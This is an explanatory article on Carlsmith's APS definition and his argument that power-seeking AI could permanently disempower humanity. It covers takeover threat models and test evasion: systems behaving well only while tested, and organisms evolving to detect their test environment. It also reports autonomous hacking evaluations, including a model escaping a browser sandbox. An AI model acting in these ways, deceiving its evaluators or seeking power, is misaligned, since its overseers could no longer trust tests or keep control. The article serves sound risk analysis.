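# APS systems: defining dangerous AI by advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness

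## The 2021 report and the argument its definition serves

An APS system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that combines advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, introduced the term to identify the AI systems that might take power from humans and keep it. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and released it in April 2021 with a note that the views were his own. His *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* condenses it for an essay collection from Oxford University Press.

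Carlsmith asks whether humans will, by 2070, build AI systems that escape human control and leave humanity permanently without power. He chose 2070 so that he and his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the answer, but his main reasoning doesn't depend on the date. He deliberately excludes from his estimate harm from governments that use obedient AI for bad ends and from AI that doesn't seek power. He also avoids several assumptions common in earlier writing on AI risk, such as a very sudden jump in capability or a single system that comes to dominate the world, as well as the older picture of AI as a maximizer of a utility function.

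### Existential catastrophe

The "existential risk" in the title is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, understands as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds two in which people survive: an irreversible collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives an example of each. A small population might live at subsistence level after a nuclear war and never rebuild an advanced civilization, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

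"Humanity" has a broad sense here. Ord writes, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*, that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Greaves likewise holds that if AI replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. So an AI takeover would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, and inferring the catastrophe from the takeover requires further argument.

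Carlsmith uses a loose working definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilization could realistically develop. He admits in a long footnote that "realistically" is hard to define. If a future counts as open whenever somebody could choose it, then excellent futures remain open under a totalitarian regime, because the regime could always decide to be kind. If each future is instead weighted by its probability, then bad news alone, such as learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers believed, could count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not resolve the problem. Greaves suggests, without claiming a conclusive case, that the two approaches are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential", in which losing potential means losing expected value.

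The argument's final step is that permanent human disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe. A future in the hands of very intelligent systems could go well if they all converged on good objectives, but Carlsmith doubts that moral truth would lead them there. If engineers program a sophisticated system to lose at chess, he argues, more intelligence won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead. He takes other reasons for convergence more seriously but doesn't explore them far, and he concedes that he has thought less about this step than about the others. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the systems they build. He is concerned about people losing power without choosing to, and thinks that sharing it with AI may turn out to be right so long as they choose it knowingly.

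### Harm that works against its own correction

Carlsmith sets his detailed argument against a broader picture in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force, and people who build agents much more intelligent than themselves are playing with fire. Some writers support this by comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate is now in human hands because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of the processes that produce AI. The remaining worry is about the kind of harm such agents could do.

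The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can be terrible, but it is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it does not try to spread or to resist the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking AI system would try to do both, possibly with more skill than the people trying to contain it. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to such a system, since evolution or a programmer has optimized them to replicate, but they lack the intelligence to plan around efforts to stop them.

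This difference changes what engineers can learn from tests. A plane cannot try to pass a test, but a system that stands to gain from passing may behave well until the test ends. If it deceives better than its examiners detect deception, a good result is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Carlsmith quotes a rudimentary case from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit the replication rate of simulated organisms, so he paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomized the test's inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, and a portion escaped deletion. This behavior came from selection,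 not planning, so the case shows that a test can produce the appearance of safety but is weaker evidence about what a planning system would do.

Trial and error also becomes riskier. Aviation became safe through a long series of crashes, each of which did limited damage. A system that can copy itself and gather resources is more like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, because it gets harder to stop the longer it is loose. Carlsmith points out that nobody requires a bridge to withstand a nuclear attack, but a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone on Earth should withstand one.

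This is why Carlsmith treats power-seeking as the main route from unintended AI behavior to existential catastrophe. An AI system that seeks no power can do a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits that harm, and by hypothesis the system won't fight to keep that power when people step in. He finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice, contain and correct such a problem before it reached an existential scale. This reasoning assumes that people would notice in time, and would be willing to act, whenever nothing was working to prevent them.

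### What the definition has to pick out

The danger in Carlsmith's argument is power-seeking. He gives a reason to expect it: power helps with almost any objective, so agents with very different objectives will tend to seek it. This hypothesis is known as instrumental convergence. The reasoning doesn't apply to most machines. More control over the electricity supply might help a thermostat keep a room warm, but the thermostat has no model of the world that includes this fact, and it can't make plans. The definition has to separate machines like this from systems that could act on the fact that power is useful.

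Carlsmith considers doing without such a definition and speaking directly of AI systems that cause catastrophes. His objection is that this leaves out *why* anyone should expect a system to behave that way. A definition by effects has a similar defect. Some forecasters use the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, and the disempowerment of all humans would certainly be one. But whether AI will do that is the very thing in dispute. Carlsmith needs properties that a system could have before it has done any damage, and these are the ones he chose:

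- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks (scientific research, hacking and persuasion are among his examples) that, done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world.
- Agentic planning: the system uses models of the world to work out plans that serve its objectives, and it carries those plans out.
- Strategic awareness: the models that the system uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over humans and the environment would bring about.

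Planning and strategic awareness allow a system to recognize that power would be useful and to act on that. Advanced capability makes the attempt a concern, because a planner that understood power but had no advanced skills would try to gain it and fail.

An APS system need not be hostile, and with the right objectives it could be very useful. The difficulty lies in how it gets its objectives. In machine learning, engineers do not usually write them down. They choose an architecture, a training task and a way of scoring performance, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until it scores well. The procedure favors any objective that produces good scores, whether or not the engineers intended it. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a system learns to reach the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze,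 the system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the arrow even in a maze where the exit is somewhere else. The system would have an objective its designers did not choose, even though the training score measured exactly what they wanted.

Carlsmith's standard for success under these conditions is that a system be "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. A system meets this standard if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any input it will actually receive, even if it would on other physically possible inputs. Misaligned power-seeking means actively trying to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

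### The six premises

Carlsmith can now state his argument. Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, and 2070 is the deadline for all of them.

1. Feasible: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentivized: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. Hard to align: APS systems that would prove practically PS-aligned in use will be much harder to build than APS systems that would fall short of this standard but look attractive enough, at least on the surface, for somebody to deploy them.
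4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together they will do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will scale to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives these premises credences, or subjective probabilities, of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, in order, which multiply to a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10 percent.

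Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, there can be incentives to build APS systems even if nobody wants a strategically aware planner as such, because training one is the cheapest way to automate some valuable task. The alignment premise claims that a tempting substitute is much easier to build than a practically PS-aligned system, which could be true even if practical PS-alignment were not very hard in absolute terms. The people who deploy the substitute may believe it is safe, or they may suspect it isn't and go ahead because a competitor will. The $1 trillion threshold, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than disempowerment, so the argument needs a separate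 premise to get from one to the other.

The term APS appears in the premises on feasibility, incentives, alignment and high-impact failures. The premises on disempowerment and catastrophe don't use the term but depend on it, because they concern power-seeking by APS systems. Carlsmith notes that systems outside the definition might also seek power, so a catastrophe of this general kind could happen even if one of the premises were false.

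Four premises of Carlsmith's argument use the term "APS", and it has to mean the same thing in each. A lower threshold for capability makes it more likely that somebody builds an APS system by 2070, but less likely that a system which barely qualifies does a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith chose to err on the side of including weaker systems, and he asks readers to remember this when they assign their own probabilities. Planning raises the same problem. Much useful software plans in a weak sense, which makes the incentives to build APS systems look strong, but the prediction that a system will seek power when power would serve its objectives requires a more robust kind of planning. Carlsmith says that sliding between weaker and stronger versions of these concepts is one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. A reader could accept each premise under a different reading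 of "APS", even if no single kind of system makes all of them true.

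## How much capability makes an AI system dangerous

For advanced capability, Carlsmith requires a system to beat the best humans at tasks that grant significant power. His examples include research, hacking, persuasion, engineering, and business, military or political strategy. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but they don't qualify because winning at chess gives them no control over anything outside the game.

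The definition applies to a system as a whole, which can be an assembly of smaller systems. Carlsmith imagines using several programs to automate a chief executive's long-term planning. One generates plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and one splits the chosen plan into tasks. Together, the programs might be able to do the executive's planning, though none could do it alone.

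The system should also be able to automate the task almost fully. If a human expert still has to supply the ideas, the expert provides part of the skill and can stop helping. But Carlsmith notes that if a person's contribution does not meaningfully constrain the overall behavior, it may not matter whether a person or a machine performs it. An example would be an employee who approves every plan without reading it.

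Finally, Carlsmith wants to pick out systems whose combined power-seeking deserves serious attention as a possible route to disempowering nearly all humans, even if no system could do that alone.

The threshold can also exclude systems that are dangerous in large numbers. A system slightly worse than the world's best hacker falls below it, but its owner could run ten thousand copies at once, which nobody can do with a human hacker. One reply is that the copies form one large system, which does outperform the best human. That reply works if the copies cooperate, but copies that act separately could still be dangerous even though each one falls below the threshold.

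### Why the threshold is not "human-level AI" or "AGI"

Carlsmith rejects the more familiar thresholds mainly because he thinks power-seeking could become dangerous before any system reached them. For example, a system could be dangerously good at hacking without being able to write good novels. Superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, is an even higher threshold.

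The familiar terms are also ambiguous. "Human-level AI" can mean a system that is as intelligent as a human in some general sense, or one that can do anything a given human can do, in which case the meaning depends on whether that human is average or exceptional. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) sometimes refers to a human-like ability to learn and sometimes to little more than "real AI". Carlsmith objects that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. He is concerned with performance, because a system that is superb at hacking would still have that skill even if it could never learn anything else.

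Because Carlsmith errs on the side of including weaker systems, his threshold is closer to a necessary condition for danger than to a sufficient one. Some systems that meet it might pose little threat, even in aggregate. A stricter threshold would include fewer harmless systems but might exclude dangerous ones. Carlsmith has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

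In a footnote for readers who want more precision, Carlsmith favors a stricter threshold, the level of automation at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This threshold describes technology as a whole, so different machines could do different tasks. Because it also takes price into account, a system that beat the best hackers at a thousand times their cost would have advanced capability but would not help to meet the threshold. Carlsmith doesn't think the threat depends on automation going this far, but he concedes in another footnote that his broader picture of humans building agents much more intelligent than themselves may need fuller automation than the APS definition implies. The intuitions behind that picture therefore apply less strongly to a system that barely meets the definition.

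### Systems with a single skill

The definition requires advanced capability at only *some* set of tasks, so a specialized system can qualify. For example, a system that plans and has strategic awareness might have hacking as its only advanced skill. It could gain power in few steps by stealing money, computing power and passwords, and by copying itself onto other people's machines. Keeping that power is harder, since people can freeze accounts, disconnect machines and cut off electricity, and outmaneuvering them takes strategy and persuasion. But the system might get those skills by taking over computers that run other AI systems.

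A system that excels only at curing cancer is a more doubtful case. Scientific research is on Carlsmith's list, and a cure would make the system's owner very rich. But other people would test, manufacture and sell the drug, and to gain anything for itself the system would have to bargain with them or deceive them, which by assumption it does no better than an ordinary person. The assumption that it excels only at curing cancer may not hold, because knowing how to kill some human cells and spare others is not far from knowing how to poison people. If it does hold, the system arguably meets the definition but poses little threat.

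Carlsmith also points out that highly specialized systems may have less need for planning and strategic awareness, in which case they would not be APS systems, however skilled they were. How several specialized systems would behave in combination is an open question.

### Where the definition is loose

"Outperforms the best humans" doesn't specify whether the comparison is with individuals or groups. Carlsmith acknowledges that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology. A system that beats every individual hacker may still lose to the hacking division of an intelligence agency. If the concern is whether people could stop the system, the agency is the better comparison.

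A task can also be defined broadly or narrowly. "Hacking", for example, includes finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, moving through a network and staying hidden for months. An AI system can more easily outperform people at a narrower task, but a narrow enough task might grant no power by itself.

Most advanced skills give power to whoever directs the system. An argument about power-seeking AI depends on how much power the system could gain by using the skill against its owner's wishes. This can be much less than the owner would gain, as with the cancer researcher.

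The phrase "today's world" is also imprecise. Carlsmith accepts that how much real-world power a skill gives can change dramatically as society and technology change. For example, forging handwritten signatures gave more power when banks relied on them. He tolerates the imprecision because his discussion doesn't depend heavily on the details. That is reasonable for a forecast about 2070, but it makes it harder to judge whether a particular system already qualifies.

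### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model attacks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range named The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model averaged 22 steps across its attempts. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, but a newer version completed that one too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Both networks were easy targets because nobody defended them and models were not penalized for setting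 off alarms.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that protects individual machines. The models started without login credentials and had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research network's administrator password. AISI had not deliberately built in a route to it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. AISI announced on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two models had succeeded. The table combines AISI's figures for the older ranges with the Zero Energy counts from Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil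 del Reino Unido*.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
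| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The test conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI puts on the public versions of its models, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's external machines. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also off. The range had no security team, so the result is not evidence that a model could avoid detection by one.

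In September, OpenAI had already designated GPT-6 Astra the first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but Zero Energy gives independent support for something close to the "high-level goal" condition, at least on a simulated network.

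None of this strictly shows that Astra outperforms the best human hackers. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do to a target, without comparing it to people, and AISI estimates that a human expert could complete The Last Ones. For Zero Energy, the one comparison is indirect. Diario TI, citing a summary by Madrobot, reports that reviewers from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined the design and found no complete route to the goal. But reviewing a design is different from attacking a network, and the models had an unintended opening through the router. The Astra models seem likely to beat nearly all human hackers on speed and cost for this kind of attack. Whether they beat the best teams at a long, covert operation against alert defenders is unknown.

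The power that such hacking skill gives a system is already changing. The NCSC now advises organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach this level of skill during 2027. More people could then launch attacks, but defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. If defenders fixed flaws quickly enough, a system with exactly Astra's skills would gain less from hacking in 2028 than in 2026, and might no longer count as having advanced capability for its hacking alone.

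### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems directly with very good human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people whom a human or an AI tried to persuade. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

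The AI systems led because they produced more text. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Carlsmith's definition concerns results, so winning by writing more still counts. But a lead that depends on fast typing might shrink in a face-to-face negotiation.

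In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 21 pence more. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

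Text persuasion therefore comes close to meeting the "best humans" half of the definition, though Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The evidence on power is much thinner. Changing a paid stranger's opinion for an afternoon is very different from persuading an engineer to hand over a password or a minister to drop a law. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that whoever deploys or controls the most capable systems could gain influence, or that cheap access could instead help small charities and activists. In both cases, the power would go to people and only indirectly to the AI.

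### Research

The systems of mid-2026 fell clearly short at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing credits for experiments. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

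The agents handled the engineering almost without help, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but they lacked judgment. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "proof by example". Automated reviews identified many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

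The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The tests covered only machine learning and used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what the best systems could do by December. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts on narrower, automatically scored research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Anyone who counts those tasks as research could say that AI has passed the best humans at research too, which is a good reason to define the task more broadly.

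None of these studies tested business, military or political strategy. But the systems' failure to write publishable papers still puts them well short of Carlsmith's stricter threshold, since open-ended research is a large exception to "roughly any task". His official threshold requires only one suitable set of tasks, and by the end of 2026 hacking was the strongest candidate. If hacking qualifies, advanced capability arrived in systems that could break into a guarded network overnight, a few months after other systems had failed to write a publishable paper in a week.

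## What counts as agentic planning

Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. A system can have the skill to break into a network without having any reason to take anything for itself. In the argument for power-seeking, that reason comes from agentic planning. Carlsmith wants this condition to pick out the kind of thinking that makes the usefulness of power relevant to what a system does. He sets aside systems that might come to value power for its own sake.

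### Choosing actions by their outcomes

Carlsmith's standard examples of agentic planning are a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, and a person who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. In such cases, he says, the planner has a model of the world that represents which actions cause which outcomes, and uses it to select actions whose outcomes rank highly by its own criteria, which are its objectives. For example, a traveler who knows when the plane leaves and how long the drive takes, and who cares more about arriving than about sleeping late, sets an early alarm.

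Some computer programs literally plan, either by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring where each one leads, or by working backward from a desired end state to a first step. Whether people do anything so orderly is disputed, but Carlsmith doesn't need to settle this, because people do something *close enough* that others can often predict their behavior by assuming they plan this way. He applies the same standard to AI systems. He places no constraints on the algorithm or on how the system represents the world, as long as treating it as a planner yields the right predictions.

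The standard therefore depends on which predictions matter. If a friend is determined to reach San Francisco and the airline cancels her flight, you can predict that she will look for another one, even if you have never seen her deal with a cancellation. Knowing someone's objectives is most useful in unfamiliar situations like this. Treating a program as a planner might let an observer predict its next chess move, but not what it would do with access to a second computer. Carlsmith doesn't specify how wide a range of situations the predictions have to cover.

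The description also separates objectives from beliefs and skills. A traveler may miss her plane because she misread the ticket, drove badly or never wanted to go. Carlsmith uses this distinction to define misaligned behavior, which has to come from a system's objectives.

Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is closer to a reflex than to planning a trip, and people often explain animal behavior by instinct or simple rules of thumb. But Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on this contrast. All complex thought consists of many simple steps, so finding simple rules inside a system does not show that it isn't planning. He treats similarity to the human examples as a matter of degree.

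Carlsmith says that agentic planning is not very different from plain "agency". He prefers to emphasize planning because people speak loosely about machines "trying" to do things. People might say that a microwave is "trying" to warm the food or that a thermostat is "trying" to keep the house at a certain temperature, but few would say that either one is *planning* to.

### What a planner can do without

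Carlsmith lists many things he does not assume about agentic planners, several of which concern their objectives. A planner does not need an explicit objective function, which is a formula inside the system that scores outcomes. He makes this point partly in response to a definition of optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues. In a trained neural network, the criteria for judging outcomes might be spread across millions of numbers, with no single part that contains them. A planner also does not need to maximize expected utility. People planning a holiday rarely use such a formula or maximize expected utility, but their friends can still predict that they will book somewhere to stay.

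A system counts as having objectives if it ranks outcomes by some criteria when it chooses what to do. The objectives need not be simple, long-term, the same in all circumstances or derived from a tidy set of basic values.

Carlsmith also counts occasional planning. A system may have no objectives until someone gives it a task, and it may plan to take a single action. This matters because many AI products wait for instructions. A definition that required ongoing, open-ended projects would exclude a system that planned expertly for an hour and then stopped.

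A system can also count as an agentic planner even if none of its parts plans on its own. It doesn't have to modify itself or keep learning after training. It needs no particular opportunities to act in the world, so a system that only answers questions can qualify. Its plans may even concern only its internal operations, such as how to divide its computing resources during a task.

These allowances make it easier for a system to count as a planner, but we can then infer less from its being one. For example, a system whose objectives last for one conversation has little use for power that would take a year to acquire.

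Carlsmith also doesn't assume that anyone can easily tell whether a system is planning. His standard is about prediction, but a system can be predictable as a planner before anyone has worked out its objectives or seen it in the situations that would reveal them.

### Which systems qualify

Carlsmith sorts a number of examples, most of them from before 2021.

| System | Agentic planning? | Reason |
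|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | It learns a model of a game, such as chess, Go or an Atari game, and uses the model to plan its moves |
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Yes | They search ahead through possible moves |
| Various self-driving cars | Yes, as Carlsmith understood them | They combine route planning with short-term predictions of traffic |
| Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill | No | They produce outcomes without using a model of the world to pursue them |
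| AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft | Unclear | Its strategies are long and flexible, but it may not represent their long-term consequences |
| GPT-3, which continues text | Unclear | It might plan what it writes, but the text need not reveal this |
| A model that only writes out a plan | No | It does not use the plan to choose actions that serve its objectives |

The researcher Katja Grace often uses the example of a forest fire. A fire tends to bring about one kind of outcome fairly robustly, which satisfies many proposed definitions of agency. Carlsmith doesn't count this as agentic planning because nothing in the fire represents the outcome.

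AlphaStar is harder to classify because two different mechanisms could produce the same play. It might represent where a strategy will lead ten minutes later and choose it for that reason. Or training might have given it a good response to each kind of position, with no representation of what comes later. Watching it win ordinary games does not show which mechanism it uses. Carlsmith thinks many animal behaviors raise the same difficulty.

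A language model can write out a plan without planning agentically. Carlsmith imagines giving a system like GPT-3 the opening words of a document that contains an excellent business plan. The system may produce a good plan, but it is only continuing the text. It doesn't choose its words to make the business succeed, and it won't go on to carry out the plan, for example by renting an office.

Companies now build agents that write plans and then act on them, a case Carlsmith's example does not cover. If the written plan guides the later actions, the system as a whole both makes and executes plans. But one of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested skipped most of the exploration it had planned. A person might do the same, so this hardly disqualifies the agent as a planner, but it shows that a system's written plan can be a poor predictor of what it will do.

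Rohin Shah, who summarized Carlsmith's report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), called this definition of agentic planning "very broad". He said it lacks many of the usual connotations of "agent" and does not require a literal planning algorithm. He meant this as clarification, not criticism. But if game-playing programs already qualify, then agentic planning by itself is neither new nor especially worrying, and the APS definition relies mostly on advanced capability and strategic awareness to exclude harmless systems.

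### Testing for agency by changing the world

"Close enough" is hard to test, and other researchers have tried to define agency more exactly. Three of their accounts bear on different parts of Carlsmith's definition. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind co-wrote all three, so their agreement on any point is not independent confirmation.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

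Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. A mouse that heads right will therefore find the cheese 70 percent of the time, and one that heads left, 30 percent. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch direction. It will also switch if they change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

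The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If they make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, then it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Carlsmith's argument depends on this kind of distinction because it concerns systems that seek power as a means to something else.

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that, under demanding assumptions, it correctly identifies the decisions in a system and the objectives behind them. Experimenters must be able to change how each part of the situation works, and the agent must be able to learn about each change. The agent must also always respond by maximizing its expected utility, which Carlsmith does not require.

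Kenton and colleagues' account also classifies some systems differently from Carlsmith's. On their account, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But the thermostat *together with its design process* is an agent, because its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training ends, the program's behavior is fixed and would not adapt to a world that worked differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard the training process as the agent, but generally not the trained program. Carlsmith counts MuZero as an agentic planner because it plans with a model, whether or not the model can still change.

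Language models complicate this contrast. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, but if a user tells a model that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, the model can avoid the command. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a human about a change in this way. By the same reasoning, a language model could pass their test without further training.

Passing it doesn't establish planning, however. The mouse can learn which way to go by trial and error, without ever thinking ahead.

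### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. The paper quantifies this idea, which is close to Carlsmith's standard. A system's behavior is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis that the system is optimizing for that outcome predicts the behavior better than chance.

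MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can be applied to a mouse that sees cheese and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. They consider hypothetical mice that pursue cheese with varying success and are otherwise as random as possible. They find the one that best predicts the real mouse, and score it by the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the real mouse did. For this mouse, the score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing by coin toss scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

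A mouse that always *avoided* the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. Easier goals also get lower scores. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area that a program had to reach, and its score for that goal fell. When they searched for whichever goal best explained the program's behavior, the score stayed high, because the program always headed for the nearest squares of the target.

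A measurement of goal-directedness depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. If researchers overlook the outcome a system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. They also need to be able to run different behaviors in the system's environment, so a record of what it did is not enough.

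A score based on behavior also doesn't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the later one. A system that wanted money only to buy paintings, and could get paintings no other way, could look as if it wanted money for its own sake.

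Their measure does not require a system to have a model of the world. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm could get the maximum score for each decision, although Carlsmith's definition excludes it.

### Proving that capable agents have world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address that missing part in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and other kinds of system. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a set of probabilities for what will happen next after each possible action in each situation. Carlsmith's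 planners need much the same kind of model, because they choose actions based on what those actions will cause.

The proof infers what an agent expects from the choices it makes. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and you want to know how often the agent "expects" it to work. You can offer the agent a choice between two goals. It can press a red button and then try to have the door open at most five times in ten pulls, or press a blue button and then try to have it open more than five times. A competent agent will press the button for the goal it is more likely to achieve. You then repeat the choice with six in place of five, then seven, and so on. If the lever works 70 percent of the time, the agent will switch from blue to red at seven. You can work out the probability from where the agent switches, and the same method works for any other action in any other situation.

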